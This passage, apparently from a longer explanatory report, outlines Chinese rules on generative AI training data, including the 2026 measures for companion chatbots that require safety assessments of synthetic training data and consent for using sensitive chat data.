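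China's general rules on generative AI, in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, require developers to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. These duties apply to all training data, so they cover generated conversations as well as human ones. A national standard on data security, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It divides its requirements by stage of training, not by whether a person or a model wrote the text. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, developers following the standard have to attach details such as the source and name of the dataset.

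The explicit rule on synthetic data is in newer measures for human-like chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities issued these measures in April 2026, effective 15 July. They cover services, such as virtual partners, that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work and study assistants that don't provide such interaction, so they would apply to the companion chatbot but not the insurer's.

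Article 11 requires a provider that trains a model on synthetic data to assess the safety of that data, but sets no method or pass mark. Providers must also make their training data more diverse and inspect it routinely. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must send the provincial authorities a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider handled its training data. Fines are small by EU standards, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a service to stop.

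The same measures forbid training on sensitive personal information from users' chats without their separate consent, unless another law allows it. Intimate conversations contain a lot of this information, so developers of companion chatbots in China have another reason to generate conversations. They also have a legal duty to check the generated conversations they use.
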